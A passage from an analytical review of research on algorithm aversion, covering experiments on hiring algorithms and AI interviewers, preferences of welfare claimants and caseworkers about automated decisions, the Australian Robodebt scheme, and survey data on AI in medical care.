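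Managers first saw the full results of 20 workers. They then made 20 hiring decisions, each between two workers. After guessing how many they had got right, they chose whether to keep their decisions or replace them with the algorithm's. They earned £2 if, in one randomly selected pair, the worker hired had done better at the job task than the other. The algorithm was a simple formula that the researchers had fitted to the results of at least 200 workers. Because managers could delegate only after making their own decisions, they could not do so to save effort, but they may have been reluctant to discard their work.

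| Role | What participants knew | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Baseline: the algorithm uses gender and test scores | 46.7% |
| Workers | The algorithm ignores gender | 59.1% |
| Workers | The algorithm's formula | 50.6% |
| Managers | Baseline: the algorithm uses gender and test scores | 34.1% |
| Managers | How many of their own hires were right | 49.8% |
| Managers | The algorithm's formula | 32.2% |

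In the baseline, most managers and most workers chose the human. The managers' preference was clear, but the workers' majority was only 53 per cent of about 250 people, which could easily be due to chance. The abstract of *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, as published in *Management Science* in 2026, again reported the effects of leaving out gender, giving feedback and explaining the algorithm, but no longer mentioned the baseline preferences.

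Keeping the decision cost a manager about 22 pence on average, because the algorithm picked the better worker 67 per cent of the time and the managers 56 per cent. Workers as a group lost nothing by choosing a manager, because one worker in each pair would get the job whoever decided. Dargnies and colleagues accept that some individuals have good reason to avoid the algorithm, but they describe both choices as algorithm aversion, a term that fits the managers better than the workers.

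The experiment's design also contributed to the managers' poor results. The managers were online participants with no training in recruitment, and the researchers gave them pairs of workers with similar scores to see whether gender would affect their choice. Performance on the tasks was also unusually easy to measure. The experiment therefore shows how people react to an algorithm that outperforms them, but not how much an algorithm would outperform a real recruiter.

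### Leaving out gender

Women did better at the job task than men with the same scores on the first two tasks, so the formula gave women an advantage. It predicted a worker's job score as

0.33 × (first score) + 0.39 × (second score) + 2.6, minus 0.35 if the worker was a man.

The algorithm predicted a score of 6.26 for a woman who scored 4 and 6 on two tasks, and 6.24 for a man who scored 5 and 6. It would therefore hire the woman, even though the man did better on one task and equally well on the other. In the closely matched pairs, women were 85 per cent of the algorithm's hires but only 63 per cent of the better performers. Managers hired too few women, at 56 per cent of their hires.

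Workers in the baseline knew that the algorithm used gender but not how. On average, they expected it to hire 52 men out of every 100 workers, and managers to hire 56. Self-interest had some influence on their choices, as both women and men were more likely to choose the algorithm if they thought it favoured their own gender more than managers did.

Dargnies and colleagues conclude that people object to gender profiling whether it helps or harms them. If self-interest explained the 12-point rise in support when the algorithm ignored gender, support should have risen most among workers who thought the algorithm was biased against their own gender. The researchers found no sign of this, and men and women responded about equally. Their conclusion is plausible, though with about 250 workers in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences between groups.

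The algorithm may also have gained support because the change made it the only option that ignored gender. Managers still knew the workers' gender, and in the baseline a worker who objected to gender profiling had no way to avoid it. The algorithm might have gained less support if the managers had been unable to see gender either.

Women who welcomed the change to a gender-blind algorithm were also giving up an advantage they did not know they had. Their support is good evidence that they liked the rule, but it doesn't show that they would have accepted it if they had known they would lose that advantage.

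### Overconfident managers

On average, managers thought they had made 11.5 correct hires out of 20, but they had made 11.2. Men accounted for the overestimate, believing they had made 11.7 correct hires when they had made 11.0. Women's estimates were accurate on average, at 11.3. Among managers who received no feedback, those who overestimated themselves more were less likely to delegate.

In the feedback group, managers learned how many hires they had got right and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or about right. The share who delegated rose from 34 to 50 per cent, and the effect was stronger the more they had overestimated themselves. Feedback also raised the share who made the choice that was better for them, whether that was to delegate or to keep the decision, from 35 to 53 per cent.

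Dargnies and colleagues conclude that overconfidence causes managers to delegate too little. Overconfidence is probably part of the cause, but managers overestimated their score by only a third of a hire on average, which is very little to explain a 16-point rise in delegation. Their estimates also imply that feedback raised delegation by about 13 points even among managers who had guessed their score exactly, and so had no overconfidence to correct. These managers may have been unsure of their guess until they saw it confirmed, or they may have been sobered to learn that they had got nine of 20 hires wrong.

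Half of the managers kept the hiring decision for themselves even after feedback. Nobody had told them how often the algorithm was right, so a manager who made 11 correct hires could still think the algorithm would get only 10 right. They may have kept the decision as much because they doubted the algorithm as because they trusted their own judgment.

### Explaining the algorithm

Showing the formula had no significant effect on participants in either role. Dargnies and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have understood it and others may have thought it too simple to work well. A formula also doesn't show how often its choices turn out to be right, which is what a manager most needs to know.

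For workers, the explanation was more informative, because it showed that men lost 0.35 points. Dargnies and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women, even though this could be expected to attract women and put men off. The explanation did seem to help men choose in their own interest. In the baseline, men were less likely than women to pick the option that gave them the better chance of a job, but this gap disappeared when workers could see the formula. Explanations can therefore be useful to the people affected even if they don't make an algorithm more popular.

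### Wanting to keep control

A manager who refuses to delegate to an algorithm may distrust it, overrate their own judgement or simply want to make the decision themselves. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, tried to separate distrust of AI from this preference for autonomy by also offering people a human delegate. In two laboratory experiments with real pay, one on hiring and one on forecasting, each participant stated how willing they were to delegate to the AI and, separately, to the human.

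Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If they had kept decisions mainly because they distrusted AI, they should have been more willing to delegate to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that algorithm aversion may have less to do with distrust of AI than with a general wish to keep control.

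Asking the same people about both agents makes this comparison stronger than one between separate groups. It rules out the explanation that people reject AI only because it is not human. It doesn't show that a desire for autonomy is the only remaining explanation, because people can have different reasons for rejecting each agent. They may dislike depending on another person, as Candrian and Scherer argued, and also doubt the AI. People who know that an agent beats the average participant may also believe they are well above average themselves.

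*Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, puts a monetary value on people's reluctance to let an algorithm decide. Participants face a series of choices between keeping a decision and delegating it to an algorithm, with the financial gain or loss from delegating varied across the choices. The point at which someone switches from keeping the decision to delegating it shows how much control is worth to them.

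Suppose a correct decision pays €10, and you are right 60 per cent of the time while the AI is right 70 per cent of the time. Delegating earns you €1 more on average. If you cared only about money, you would delegate even if it cost you 90 cents. If you instead refuse to delegate until someone offers you a bonus of 50 cents, you are giving up €1.50 to keep the decision. In general,

value of control = prize × (agent's success rate − your success rate) + smallest bonus you would accept.

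The last term is negative for someone who would pay to delegate. If your value of control were €1.50 with an AI delegate and €1.80 with an equally good human one, the 30-cent difference would measure how much more reluctant you are to rely on the human.

The €1.50 is harder to interpret. It measures a pure preference for autonomy only if you know both success rates and believe that they apply to you. If you think you are right 75 per cent of the time, delegating seems to lose you 50 cents, so demanding a 50-cent bonus would show no attachment to control. Measuring autonomy therefore depends heavily on giving people feedback on their own performance, as Dargnies and colleagues did with managers. If a manager knows both their own score and the algorithm's and still pays to keep the decision, there are few explanations other than a preference for autonomy.

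In the baseline, 34 per cent of managers and 47 per cent of workers chose the algorithm, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. A preference for autonomy may explain part of it, because managers who delegate lose control of the decision, whereas workers never had it. Managers' overconfidence may explain another part, since workers were not comparing the algorithm with their own skill at hiring.

### Why good candidates want accurate recruiters

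Workers have a different kind of self-interest. *OK computer* (Fumagalli, Rezaei and Salomons, 2022) reports two experiments, with real pay, that measured how much workers on an online platform would pay for a human or an algorithm to evaluate them. The human and the algorithm received the same information about each worker, so any difference in what workers would pay had to come from how they thought each would use it.

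Workers thought human recruiters made more mistakes and gave more weight to personal characteristics, and that algorithms gave more weight to how well someone had done the task. When workers were given information about their own performance, those who had done well compared with others preferred the algorithm, while those who had done less well preferred the human. There was some sign that beliefs about gender bias also affected their choice.

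The results of Dargnies and colleagues show why this makes sense. Ignoring ties, the better worker in a pair had about a 67 per cent chance of getting the job from the algorithm and a 56 per cent chance from a manager. The weaker worker had a 33 per cent chance from the algorithm and 44 per cent from a manager. With 50 pence at stake, the algorithm was worth about 5.5 pence more than a manager to the better worker and 5.5 pence less to the weaker one. Workers could only guess how they compared with others, but for every ten more people out of 100 they thought they had beaten, they were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm.

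Applicants for the same job therefore have opposing interests in how accurate the hiring decision is. A weak candidate who prefers a human recruiter may still agree with a strong candidate that the algorithm is more accurate. This conflict is not visible in surveys that report a single level of support among applicants, and the result may depend on how many respondents expect to do well.

### Choosing an AI interviewer

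These experiments used small sums and invented jobs. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied real applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. They randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. In the largest group, an AI voice agent called Anna interviewed applicants by telephone. In another, a human recruiter interviewed them by telephone, and in the third, applicants could choose between Anna and a human recruiter.

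Of those who made a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. The share was 82 per cent among people who applied remotely and 69 per cent among those who walked into one of the firm's offices.

The choice covered only who conducted the interview. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test and then decided whether to offer the job. The AI told applicants this at the start of the call. Applicants who chose the AI interviewer were therefore accepting AI only to collect information in a hybrid decision.

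Convenience may explain much of the result. Applicants could speak to the AI at any time, including immediately after receiving the invitation, while a human recruiter had to find a time for the interview. People's opinions of AI made less difference. Among survey respondents who thought AI would be good for them at work, 77 per cent chose the AI interviewer, compared with 65 per cent of those who thought it would be bad for them.

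How the firm offered the choice may also have mattered. If applicants did not respond to the invitation in time, the AI called them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. At the offices, human recruiters asked. People may find it awkward to turn down whoever is asking, which could have widened the gap between remote and walk-in applicants.

| Outcome for all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
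|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The firm's recruiters had not expected these results. After the experiment ended, 173 of them predicted what it had found. Only 15 per cent thought that AI interviews would lead to more offers, while 49 per cent expected no difference and 36 per cent expected fewer. Nearly half (48 per cent) expected retention to fall, and 61 per cent thought the AI's interviews would be worse. Most of these recruiters had already reviewed interviews by the AI, so inexperience is not the obvious explanation. They may have overrated their own interviewing, much as some managers overrated their hiring. They also had reason to feel threatened, since two thirds expected AI to have a major impact on them and only 12 per cent expected that impact to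 be generally positive.

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the extra offers partly to better information. The AI covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter for human recruiters. The revised *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports that the people hired were no less productive, and that the AI's interviews were more consistent while still adapting to each applicant.

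Among walk-in applicants, recruiters gave higher interview scores to people the AI had interviewed, but relied less on those scores when deciding whether to make an offer. A one-standard-deviation rise in the interview score was associated with a rise in the chance of an offer of 10 percentage points when the recruiter had done the interview, and 7 points when the AI had. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test when the AI had done the interview.

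Applicants who had no choice of interviewer also showed little objection to AI. Their average willingness to recommend the firm to a friend, on a ten-point scale, was 8.97 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, not a significant difference. They found the AI less natural, but only 3.3 per cent of those it interviewed reported feeling discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6 per cent of those interviewed by a human. Only 14 per cent of the people invited to the survey completed it, so it may underrepresent unhappy applicants. In about 5 per cent of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to continue because they did not want to talk to an AI.

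### What the choice reveals about applicants

Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language and 47.5 out of 100 for analytical skills, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a human. This looks like the reverse of what Fumagalli and colleagues found, but their workers were choosing who would evaluate them. In the Philippines, a human would evaluate everyone, so weak candidates did not risk a stricter evaluation by choosing the AI. Some may also have felt less nervous about their English when speaking to a machine.

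An employer who notices this pattern could hold the choice against applicants. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi's model of this, based on the same experiment. If firms ignore which interviewer applicants choose, applicants gain and firms lose, because applicants pick the interviewer that makes them look better. If firms use the choice without applicants knowing, they hire more accurately, which benefits strong applicants and harms weak ones. Even when everyone understands what the choice reveals, weak applicants remain worse off than under random assignment.

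These results come from a model and depend on how firms and applicants would respond to each other. Still, they show a problem with treating choice as a simple way to respect what affected people want. Applicants can safely express a preference only if the employer promises not to use it in judging them, and they cannot easily check whether the employer keeps that promise.

### Letting AI decide

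Applicants are less welcoming when AI influences the result. *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures*, by Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, reports four studies in which people on an online platform imagined being job applicants. They rated hiring by an algorithm as less fair than hiring by a human, whether or not the human had an algorithm's help and whether or not the result was in their favour. One likely reason was that they believed an algorithm would miss what made them unique. Applicants in the Philippines could leave that judgement to a human recruiter.

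Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much job seekers care whether a human makes the decision. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied randomly in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what safeguards they offered.

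| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |

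Job seekers valued having a human decide about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of one in five qualified applicants. They seem to value it for more than accuracy, since the researchers stated each system's error rate separately. But the choices were hypothetical, and respondents may have doubted that a stated error rate would apply to them.

In the second row, AI screens applicants first and a human sees only those who pass. Respondents found this almost as attractive as having a human decide every case. They may not have thought through what screening meant. If so, an employer could win applicants' acceptance by adding a human decision-maker who never sees most of the people rejected.

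Explanations made systems more attractive in Wang and colleagues' study, but showing workers the formula made no difference in Dargnies and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues promised a "meaningful" explanation of the decision, while Dargnies and colleagues gave workers an equation before any decision was made. It is also easy to favour an explanation when it is one item in a list of features and nobody has to read it.

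*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes two studies in which applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection.

### People who don't apply

Studies of interviewers and decision-makers usually begin with people who have already applied, so they miss anyone AI has deterred from applying. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower among people told that AI would match them with employers than among those told that humans would, or told nothing about the matching. The study is about jobseekers' expectations of competition, so the drop is not a simple measure of dislike for AI. People may stay away because they think AI matching will change how many rivals they face.

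*Better Together* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) reports an even larger loss. When a recruitment platform made an AI interview compulsory, 75 per cent of the candidates it invited did not complete one. This figure is not directly comparable with the 78 per cent who chose AI in the Philippines, because those applicants were choosing between two interviews, while these candidates were deciding whether to do an extra one at all. Completion seemed to depend more on how keen people were to find a job than on how well they were likely to do, so many would probably have skipped an interview with a human too.

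*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) isolated the effect of the evaluator in an online experiment with real pay. Participants wrote a job application and then decided whether to submit it to a human, to ChatGPT, or to either one with advice from the other. A successful application paid well, while people who did not apply received a safe alternative. Compared with human evaluation, evaluation by ChatGPT alone lowered application rates by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Rates also fell when a human and ChatGPT advised each other, so human involvement did not fully reassure people.

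Whether evaluators could see applicants' gender made no difference. The researchers hid gender from both human and AI evaluators, whereas Dargnies and colleagues had hidden it only from the algorithm. This contrast fits the idea that a gender-blind algorithm appeals to people mainly when human evaluators can see gender, though deciding whether to apply is a different choice from picking an evaluator.

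Irlenbusch and colleagues had ChatGPT evaluate every application, including the ones participants chose not to submit. An earlier task had shown which participants liked to compete. Competitive men kept applying whoever the evaluator was, often because they overrated their chances. AI mainly put off people who disliked competition. Women in that group applied least often and underestimated how well they would do, but their applications received the highest scores when ChatGPT alone judged them.

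## Welfare benefits: claimants and everyone else

People who need welfare benefits usually have only one agency to apply to, whereas a jobseeker who dislikes AI hiring can look for another employer. Claimants are also a minority, so governments that consult the general public about automating benefits mostly hear from people who don't claim them. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three online studies, with 3,249 people in the US and UK, that compared what claimants and non-claimants wanted and tested how well each group understood the other.

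### Faster decisions, more mistakes

Agencies expect AI to decide applications faster, but systems designed to detect fraud can also turn down people who are entitled to help. In February 2022, researchers put this trade-off to 987 US adults, representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity. In the scenarios, a public servant would take eight weeks on average, while an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5 to 30 per cent more false rejections. Participants rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations of speed and false rejections on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

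The second study, in September 2022, asked 1,462 people in the UK about Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households. Nearly half of the participants were claiming it. A public servant would take four weeks to decide a claim, while the AI would be up to three weeks faster but would make up to 20 per cent more false rejections. As in the US, the answers had no effect on anyone's benefits.

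From the answers, the researchers calculated how many extra false rejections would cancel out the appeal of getting a decision a week sooner:

exchange rate = rise in preference for AI per week saved ÷ fall in preference for AI per extra percentage point of false rejections.

On average, each week saved made up for an extra 2.4 percentage points of false rejections in the US and 5 in the UK. US participants would therefore have liked an AI that was three weeks faster with 10 per cent more false rejections about as much as one that was four weeks faster with 12.4 per cent more. They might not have wanted either, since someone who rates both at 20 still clearly prefers a public servant.

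For each week cut from the wait, participants traded 5 percentage points of accuracy in the UK and 2.4 in the US. This difference probably has more to do with the scenarios than with national attitudes, because a week was a quarter of the usual wait in the UK scenario and an eighth in the American one. For each 1 per cent cut from the wait, participants in both countries traded about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy (5 ÷ 25 in the UK and 2.4 ÷ 12.5 in the US).

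A government would also be unwise to treat these rates as a precise limit on acceptable errors. "30% more false rejections" could mean 30 more for every 100 applications, or 13 where a public servant would make 10. Dong and colleagues treat the figures as percentage points, but some participants may have read them as relative increases.

### The gap between claimants and non-claimants

About half of the participants in each study answered from their own position. Claimants imagined applying for a benefit, and non-claimants considered an application by someone else in their city. At every combination of speed and accuracy, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 in the UK.

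These gaps are small. Answers varied far more within each group than between the groups, although the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the research, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), describes "a clear divide". When the AI and the public servant performed equally well in the UK study, the standard deviation of the answers was 28.7 points, about five times the gap. If answers followed a normal distribution with that spread, a randomly chosen claimant would be less willing to accept AI than a randomly chosen non-claimant only about 56 per cent of the time.

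In the US, the gap was widest, at about 13 points, when the AI was only slightly faster and made only a few more mistakes, so fear of extra mistakes is unlikely to be claimants' only reason for preferring a public servant. The UK participants as a whole also showed mild algorithm aversion in the strict sense, leaning slightly towards a public servant, with an average score of 45.4, when the AI was just as fast and accurate.

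Some UK participants read that claimants unhappy with the AI's decision could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but it did not significantly change their preferences, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large effect. By contrast, the job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues were clearly more attracted to hiring systems that offered human review on request. They were comparing lists of features, which may have made the safeguard stand out. Benefit claimants also have a good reason to value appeals less, because someone who wins an appeal may already have gone weeks without money.

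When participants disliked an AI program, they also tended to say that adopting it would lower their trust in the government. The correlation was 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among non-claimants. But participants answered the two questions together, so they may have been expressing the same dislike twice.

### Predicting what claimants want

The other participants answered as they thought the opposite group would. In the US, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8. In the UK, the researchers paid participants three pence for each prediction within five points of the other group's average, up to a total of 60 pence on top of a £1.60 fee. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 0.9 points, which was not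 significantly different from zero.

The table shows how far each group adjusted its answers. The average of 50 for non-claimants' own answers is invented, but the differences come from the studies.

| Whose answers | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Non-claimants, for themselves | 50 | 50 |
| Claimants, for themselves | 44.1 | 44.3 |
| Non-claimants, answering as claimants | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Claimants, answering as non-claimants | 45.2 | 49.1 |

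In the US, neither group moved far from its own opinion. Non-claimants gave almost the same answers whether they imagined applying themselves or thought about a stranger's application, so the gap between the groups probably isn't just due to the different wording of the question. The US study also tested imagination more than prediction, since non-claimants read "You are applying for a social benefit" and weren't rewarded for matching what real claimants said.

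UK participants were rewarded for accuracy. Claimants' estimates moved most of the way towards non-claimants' real average, while non-claimants' estimates moved only about a quarter of the way towards claimants'. This result, which the researchers had predicted and registered in advance, is the best evidence that claimants understand non-claimants' views better than non-claimants understand theirs. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) acknowledge in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* that the US study was exploratory. Its errors of 6.4 and 4.8 points are too close to show that either group is the better judge.

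The researchers suggest that people with less power have more reason to learn how the majority thinks. The results don't support the simpler explanation that most claimants can remember a time when they were not claiming, because there was no credible evidence that non-claimants who had claimed benefits in the past predicted better than other non-claimants. Knowing a current claimant or expecting to become one did not seem to help either. An official who once claimed benefits therefore shouldn't assume that they know what claimants want now.

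### What an average hides

Errors in prediction would matter less if governments could rely on opinion polls. But even an accurate poll of the whole population says little about a small group within it. Using the same invented starting point of 50 for non-claimants, claimants in the US would average 44.1. If 80 per cent of the population are non-claimants and 20 per cent are claimants, as in the US sample, the overall average is

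0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 44.1 = 48.8.

The overall average is 1.2 points from the average non-claimant and 4.7 points from the average claimant. Both distances depend only on the 5.9-point gap between the groups and claimants' 20 per cent share of the population, which are real findings, so a different starting point would give the same distances. The average's distance from one group equals the gap multiplied by the other group's share of the population. If only 5 per cent of people claimed a benefit, the average would be 49.7, or 5.6 points from the claimants.

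Asking non-claimants to take claimants' perspective would not solve the problem. In the US, the resulting estimate would be 50.5, which is further from claimants' actual average than the ordinary poll's result.

A difference of 4.7 points will often not affect the decision, because both groups will agree about a system that most people strongly like or dislike. It matters when average willingness is close to the threshold a government uses. If the government adopted AI whenever average willingness exceeded 45, it would go ahead with a score of 48.8, even though the average among claimants would be below 45. Reporting claimants' answers separately would easily reveal the conflict, but it would not settle whether their preferences should count for more than those of the taxpayers who fund the system.

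### Choosing between two AI programs

In the third study, in December 2024, the researchers asked 800 people in the US, half of them claimants, to choose 30 times between two AI programs. They told them that public servants took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30 per cent of applications. Each program cut the wait by up to half and raised the chance of a false rejection by up to half. This time the researchers explained that a 10 per cent higher chance meant 33 per cent instead of 30.

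The table shows how much each change affected the chance that participants answering from their own position would choose a program.

| Change to the program | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 10% shorter | +1 point | +6 points |
| Wait 50% shorter | +11 points | +19 points |
| False rejections 10% more likely | −12 points | −11 points |
| False rejections 50% more likely | −58 points | −64 points |

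Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did. They also gave accuracy about 9 per cent less weight, so the study does not support Dong and colleagues' suggestion that claimants are more averse to AI's mistakes. The study also does not show whether claimants preferred a human, because both options were AI.

Claimants cared less about speed than non-claimants did, which is surprising because claimants are the ones who have to wait. They may have thought less about the wait because they were already receiving benefits. Non-claimants may have valued speed as part of an efficient public service, even when somebody else was applying. Careless answers are a less likely explanation because they would have reduced the weight of speed and accuracy by similar proportions. The researchers suggest that claimants may have priorities that non-claimants fail to recognise, but the study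 offered only two features, speed and accuracy.

The difference in how well the groups understood each other was also less clear. Non-claimants overestimated the importance of speed to claimants by 8.2 points, while claimants underestimated its importance to non-claimants by only 1.8, which was not statistically significant. But claimants made the larger mistake about accuracy, underestimating its importance to non-claimants by 8.0 points, while non-claimants overestimated its importance to claimants by 4.9. Together, the three studies provide fairly good evidence that claimants and non-claimants want somewhat different things, and weaker evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them.

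### What caseworkers want

Caseworkers deal with claimants every day, but ministers and senior officials usually decide which systems caseworkers use. Dietz, Osiander and colleagues (2025), in *Are case managers willing to entrust counseling tasks to artificial intelligence?*, studied caseworkers in Germany's public employment service, which helps people find work and administers unemployment benefits. Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI*, report that caseworkers' acceptance of AI depended critically on whether they felt they would keep their discretion. Emphasising contact with clients as part of their professional identity made no significant difference to their acceptance.

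In a related experiment, caseworkers compared imaginary systems for choosing training courses. They preferred systems that the service had developed itself, that saved time, and that gave understandable recommendations they could ignore.

Bauer and colleagues also interviewed caseworkers about a tool that recommends jobs. The caseworkers' comments were mostly favourable. They found their current matching system too rigid and hoped that AI would leave them more time for clients. They did not seem afraid of being replaced, but they wanted to know where the recommendations came from. They also thought jobseekers should know that the recommendations were not binding. The interviewers belonged to the project developing the tool, which may have made some caseworkers more polite about it.

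Letting caseworkers keep their discretion, as they wish, can make predictions less accurate. Bauer and colleagues describe research in which an algorithm predicted whether jobseekers would find work more accurately than either caseworkers or the jobseekers themselves. Caseworkers were more pessimistic than the algorithm, and jobseekers were more optimistic. Combining the algorithm's predictions with caseworkers' assessments could improve accuracy further, which supports hybrid decisions.

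Officials also say they care about what AI would do for clients. König and Weißmüller (2025), in *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients*, asked 300 German civil servants to choose between hypothetical AI systems for conversations that normally call for empathy. The systems' ability to serve clients well mattered most, ahead of efficiency gains and organisational norms. König and Weißmüller see this as a sign of commitment to public service. That may be partly right, but civil servants also know that helping clients sounds like a better reason than reducing their own workload.

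*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of US child welfare workers discussing real decisions about whether the government should intervene in a family. The workers paid attention to extreme risk scores and ignored middling ones. They rarely changed a decision to match a score, but they did not reject the scores on principle. A government that expects such scores to change many decisions may be disappointed even when its staff have no objection to them.

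Both caseworkers and the people they serve seem more comfortable with AI when it handles only part of a case. Drobotowicz, Ylipulli and colleagues (2026), in *Automate, Assist, Avoid*, interviewed caseworkers at a Finnish public institution and broke their decisions into smaller tasks to find out where language models might help. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), people who tried a language model that gives information about food benefits in the US were happy to use AI for simple tasks such as gathering objective criteria, but preferred a human caseworker to determine eligibility. Some worried about AI making the decision even though the tool only provided information, so an agency may meet resistance to delegation even when it uses AI only for advice.

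### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, automated decisions about benefits without the agreement of the people affected. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI in today's sense, and its errors came from the rule the government had chosen.

Beach (2026), the federal judge who approved the latest compensation settlement, explains how Robodebt worked in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government took a person's income figure from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why or owe the government money.

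Suppose someone had no income for the first half of a year, claimed benefits, and then earned A$26,000 in a job during the second half. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. They had truthfully reported earning nothing in the first 13, but the scheme would treat all 13 as possible overpayments. (The example is invented, but anyone with irregular work could face the same problem.)

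In 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a February 2015 briefing to ministers stated that legislation would be needed. By March, the proposal being prepared for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required, left out averaging, and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, with most of the savings coming from this proposal.

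Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined a person's file, spoke to them and could require information from employers before deciding whether there was a debt. The scheme instead treated unconfirmed tax data as the main evidence and left recipients to provide the details, according to an extract from the public inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. Keeping a human decision-maker would have served both groups in this case, because the officers' discretion had protected recipients and given the officers more control over their work.

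Recipients could contest a debt, but this was hard. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, they often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, though the department had the power to demand these records itself. During some periods, its letters did not include a phone number or explain how it had calculated the debt, and staff at its offices often could not resolve the problem. A legal right to human review would have been of limited use to someone who could not find their old payslips.

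Some people did appeal, and the tribunal that heard their cases repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it. An appeal could cancel one person's debt while others continued to receive demands based on the same method. This weakness is more serious than any described to Dong and colleagues' participants, and it may be one reason why the promise of an appeal does little to reassure people.

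By the end, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took some of the money from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts. The public inquiry described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage the prime minister, Albanese, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the benefits agency design its policies primarily around the people they are meant to serve.

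Recipients had more success when they acted together. They began a class action in November 2019, the month the scheme ended, and won a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The inquiry then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, and two recipients sought to reopen the case. In June 2026, the court approved up to A$475 million in further compensation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for it. Those who choose a fixed payment will receive A$1,000 or A$1,750, while those who seek more must provide evidence of their losses and may have to wait until July 2028.

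## Medical treatment: doctors, patients and relatives

In medicine, the doctor is the decision-maker who could hand a diagnosis or a choice of treatment to AI. Doctors normally need a patient's consent before treating them, so patients can refuse, which people caught up in Robodebt could not do. But patients consent to the treatment, not to how the doctor chose it, so they can agree to an operation without knowing that AI recommended it. When a patient is unable to decide, a relative often has to, and researchers have proposed AI systems to help with those decisions too.

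### Support for advice and support for decisions

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults about AI in healthcare. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60 per cent were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30 per cent were comfortable. Another 10 per cent were unsure, according to the news report *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). Among people on lower incomes, 22 per cent were comfortable, compared with 43 per cent of those on higher incomes.

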